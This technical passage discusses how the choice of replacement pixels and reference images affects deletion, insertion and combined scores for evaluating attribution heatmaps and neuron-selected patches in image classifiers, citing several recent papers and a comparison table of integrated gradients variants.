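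Picard and colleagues object that realistic replacement pixels can contain the same evidence that the deletion test is meant to remove. They use an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A correct explanation would mark the snow as important, and the deletion test would then remove it. But if other snow remains in the picture, an inpainting model is likely to fill the gap with more snow. The class score then hardly changes, so the correct explanation does poorly on the test.

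A wrong explanation that marks the animal doesn't necessarily do worse, because the inpainting model may paint snow over the animal and strengthen the evidence for the class. In another of the paper's examples, one explanation selected scattered pixels and the other selected more coherent areas. The inpainting model reconstructed nearly the same scene from both, so the two explanations would get similar deletion scores.

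These examples are strong objections to using inpainting as a general test when nobody knows what the network relies on. They matter less when an engineer wants to test a specific feature, such as whether a polar bear's nose affects the answer. The engineer can sensibly replace the nose with fur, provided someone checks the result. For the husky classifier, the engineer could use the inpainting model to replace the snow with grass. Both edits require a guess about which feature matters, whereas an automatic test is supposed to work without one.

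### Would a combined score solve the problem?

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed the Symmetric Relevance Gain in 2024 to make test results more consistent. According to Picard and colleagues, it is the insertion score minus the deletion score. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) used it on VGG-16 and two other networks because either score alone can rank explanations inconsistently when the replacement pixels change.

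Subtracting one test's total from the other's removes an effect of the replacement that is the same in both tests, but not one that depends on which pixels the test replaces. For example, if the replacement pixels lower the class score by 0.1 at every step of both tests, the two totals fall by the same amount and their difference stays the same.

In the two-pixel network, changing the replacement pixels changes which method wins, even though the test uses both deletion and insertion. When the test sets pixels to zero, the combined score is 6 for gradient times input and 4 for the plain gradient. When it adds noise between −1 and 0, the scores are 1 and 2, respectively.

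Blücher and colleagues found more stable rankings when they tested the combined score on six heatmap methods. Picard and colleagues tested it with 12 methods and 10 replacement schemes on a ResNet-50, and found it as unstable as the separate scores. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues tested only schemes that remove relatively little information. Both results could be right, since similar replacements may give similar rankings even if very different ones don't. But if the replacements all leave much of the information in place, agreement between them is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

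### Changing the explanation's own reference image

So far, the replacement pixels belonged to the test and the explanations stayed the same. Integrated gradients also uses a reference image to calculate the explanation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured how much this choice matters, using 500 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-18. They compared three methods that differ in how they change the reference image into the picture:

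- Integrated gradients changes all the pixels together, at a constant rate.
- Guided integrated gradients first changes the pixels to which the output is least sensitive.
- Spectral integrated gradients, their own method, introduces the large structures first and the fine details later.

The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | Black image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
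|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The score for integrated gradients nearly doubles when a blurred copy replaces the black image. The guided method comes first by a small margin when the baseline is the average colour. The spectral method has the highest average score and varies least, which supports Kim and colleagues' claim that it is less sensitive to the baseline.

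But the choice of reference affects how much better the new method appears. Its lead over integrated gradients is 0.189 with a black image and 0.010 with a blurred copy. The paper's main comparisons use a black image for both methods, which is the reference that integrated gradients does worst with. If the test removed pixels by blurring, the scores in the last column might also be too favourable to a blurred reference.

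Kim and colleagues also used a test that replaces the most important pixels of every picture with average values, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. The replacement pixels are therefore part of the new network's training data. On CIFAR-10, replacing the half of the pixels that the spectral method ranked most important reduced accuracy to about 30%, a larger drop than with the other methods.

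*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out a weakness of this approach. Suppose two features always occur together and the original network uses only one of them. A correct explanation marks that feature, but a new network trained without it can learn to use the other and be just as accurate, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

### References chosen by the network's output

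Another way to choose a reference is to look for an input on which the network is undecided. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, recommend a reference that resembles the training data and lies on the decision boundary, where the network gives two classes equal probability. It should also be the closest such point to the input being explained, so that the path between them doesn't cross the boundary again.

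The search starts from an example and moves it towards a randomly chosen example of the other class. The steps are larger when the probability is further from 0.5. At a probability of 0.9, for instance, the first step can cover 40% of the distance. The search changes direction whenever the predicted class changes, and stops when the probability is close enough to 0.5. The user then picks the closest of the boundary points found.

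Morasso and colleagues tested this only with integrated gradients and synthetic data, which ranged from points with two features to simulated brain images with 5,290 features. All the tasks had two classes, like the person detector in the resampling paper. A classifier with 1,000 classes has many boundaries between classes, so the user would also have to decide which other class to compare with "polar bear".

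One argument for using the closest boundary point as the baseline is that it makes the importance scores positive. In a linear network, however, it gives each pixel the same share of importance as the w²-rule does, and that share depends only on the weights. The shares are therefore the same for every image, so positive scores are not evidence that the baseline suits the image.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) instead chooses a target for the output, usually equal probability for every class (0.001 each with 1,000 classes). Starting from the original picture, the method changes the pixels in small steps to move the network's probabilities towards this target, and adds up the gradients along the way. On six ImageNet networks, it clearly improved one test score and was competitive on others. The user doesn't have to pick a reference image, but must still decide that equal probabilities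 mean "no information". The method also may not reach the target exactly.

These two proposals conflict with the advice of Picard and colleagues, who want a reference that doesn't depend on the picture. The conflict arises partly because Picard and colleagues need a reference for a different purpose, to remove information in a test. A reference close to the picture keeps most of the scene, so it is better for explaining what would change the network's decision than for measuring what the whole picture contributes.

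### What follows for patches chosen through neurons

Changing the replacement pixels wouldn't change APPLE's rankings or its localisation scores of over 90%, because neither involves replacing pixels. It could change the result of the check that Konam and colleagues proposed. No published test seems to have blocked out patches chosen through neurons and compared several replacements, so any estimate of the effect has to be inferred from heatmap research.

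Changing the replacement pixels could matter less for patches than for heatmaps. A patch is a solid square, so removing it doesn't leave isolated pixels. Its shape also reveals little about the object, whereas the network could still recognize a bear from a bear-shaped hole. Kim and colleagues mention this leakage through the shape of the removed area as a known weakness of deletion and insertion tests. But the network may respond to the square's straight edges.

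The effect of the replacement pixels also depends on how many patches are blocked. One patch from layer 7 of VGG-16 covers about 3% of the picture, so blocking it leaves most of the picture intact. The 15 patches in the APPLE paper could cover up to 32%. The 35 patches in Konam's thesis have a combined area larger than the whole picture, so blocking all of them could leave almost nothing but replacement pixels. Blocking one patch at a time would avoid most of this problem, but it could miss features that appear in several patches.

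Patch size could also distort the correlation between importance and the change in score. A layer-7 patch has 2.8 times the area of a layer-5 patch, so blocking it would probably change the score more, even if its neuron were no more important. The check should therefore compare patches within the same layer.

It would also need random patches of the same size as a control. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* blocked a box around the centre of each heatmap and found that all the reference images did about equally well, and only slightly better than a heatmap of random noise. The article suggests this is because the object is usually in the middle of the picture. A patch chosen by APPLE could lower the score just by being near the middle, so the random patches should come from similar positions.

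If the four APPLE measures gave similar results in this check, as they did for localisation, the choice of replacement pixels could easily determine which measure ranked first. The results of Picard and colleagues make this plausible, but their methods rank every pixel in an image, while APPLE selects a few squares.

The choice of replacement pixels can directly affect how conductance and DeepLIFT rank neurons, because both take each neuron's reference activation from a reference image. The large change in the score for integrated gradients suggests that conductance, which follows the same kind of path, could also select different neurons with a black image than with a blurred one. But Kim and colleagues measured the quality of heatmaps, so their figures don't show how many of the top five neurons in a layer would change.
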